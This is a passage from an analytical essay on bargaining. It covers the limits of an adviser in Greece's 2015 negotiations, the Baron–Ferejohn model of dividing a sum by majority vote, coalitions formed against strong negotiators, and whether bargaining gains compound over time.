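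Better advice could still have spared Greece large losses. An adviser that predicted the run on deposits might have told the government to settle before the banks closed, or to get a written promise of funding in February. It could have designed the payments system in weeks. But it couldn't have lent Greece money, and Tsipras came back from Moscow in April without a loan. It also couldn't have made voters willing to leave the euro. Varoufakis proposed a strategy that Tsipras declined to carry out, and a cleverer adviser would have had no more authority than Varoufakis did.

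### Dividing a sum by majority vote

In both of those disputes, the alternatives left the weaker side little room to bargain, but they restrict the result much less when three parties can decide by majority. Suppose three parties in a coalition government have 90 million euros to divide among their regions, and any two can outvote the third. Parties A and B might agree to take 45 million each. Party C, left with nothing, can offer B 50 million and keep 40 million. A can then offer C 45 million and keep 45 million, which leaves B with nothing.

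The process has no natural end, because in any division at least one party gets something, and the other two could split that party's money and both be better off. Even if each party gets 30 million, two of them can agree to take 45 million each and leave the third with nothing. An observer who knew all the parties' limits still couldn't predict which two would make the final deal.

In *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989), David Baron and John Ferejohn showed how a procedure can settle the matter. Chance picks one member to propose a division, and the others vote on it as it stands. If it fails, chance picks a proposer again. Let δ be the discount factor. Before anyone knows who will propose, three identical parties each expect a third of the money. A party will therefore vote for any proposal that gives it at least δ/3, the value today of waiting for another round. The proposer needs only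 one other vote, so it pays one party that amount, gives the third party nothing and keeps

1 − δ/3.

If the parties are very patient, the proposer gets about 60 million, its partner gets 30 million and the third party gets nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 63 million. For any odd number of members *n*, the proposer's share is

1 − δ(*n* − 1) / (2*n*),

which stays above one half however large the legislature is.

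These shares assume that members ignore what happened in earlier rounds. Baron and Ferejohn also proved that any division can be an equilibrium if there are at least five members, and they are patient enough and can reward and punish each other for past votes. Andrzej Baranski and Rebecca Morton pooled the laboratory experiments on this game in 2022 and found that proposers usually took less than the formula predicts.

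Choosing partners well can matter more here than in a sale with one buyer. The party randomly chosen to propose gets about 60 million instead of the 30 million it could expect beforehand, although it would be no better off than the others if its proposal failed. The right to propose often belongs to an office, such as a committee chair, and an adviser can't give its client that office. But outside a formal vote, a client can make the first call, and an adviser might be very good at working out whom to call and what to offer.

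A reputation for winning can cancel some of that advantage. If A and B know that C will hold out for 40 million instead of 30 million, each will find the other a cheaper partner than C. C would then get money only when it made the proposal, and would average about 20 million. Others may therefore form coalitions against a negotiator who keeps out-bargaining them.

### Whether bounded gains add up

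An advantage that is small in any one deal could still grow if each gain left the winner with more resources for the next. A firm's annual edge from better negotiating is roughly the extra share of the surplus it wins, multiplied by the ratio of the year's surplus to the firm's resources. If its deals create a surplus worth 20% of its resources each year, an adviser that raises its share by 10 percentage points gives it an edge of 2% a year.

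The following figures are an illustration rather than a forecast. They assume the firm reinvests every gain, the edge never changes and nobody responds.

| Edge per year | Relative position after 10 years | Years until the relative position doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.05 | 139 |
| 2% | 1.22 | 35 |
| 10% | 2.59 | About 7 |

If a surplus is worth 20% of a firm's resources and the firm has been getting half, it would need the whole surplus to reach an edge of 10%. A much larger surplus would make 10% easier to reach, but whether the firm had one to bargain over would depend on the size of its business and its opportunities.

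Rivals would also have seven years to buy a similar adviser. If the edge halves every year as they catch up, a firm that starts with a 10% edge ends up only about 21% ahead, however long it continues, and one that starts with 2% ends up about 4% ahead. Over the long run, how quickly rivals respond matters more than the size of the first advantage.

The calculation could also understate the effect, because money improves a firm's alternatives. A richer firm can wait longer, pay for a second supplier or survive a price war. Suppose two sides each discount the future at 10% a year, and then one becomes rich enough to be more patient and discounts at 8%. With quick offers, Rubinstein's formula raises its share from 50% to about 56%, even if its adviser is no better than before. Past gains would then be relaxing the limits on what the adviser can win, although the firm would still have to spend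 the money and wait for the results, as Lithuania did.
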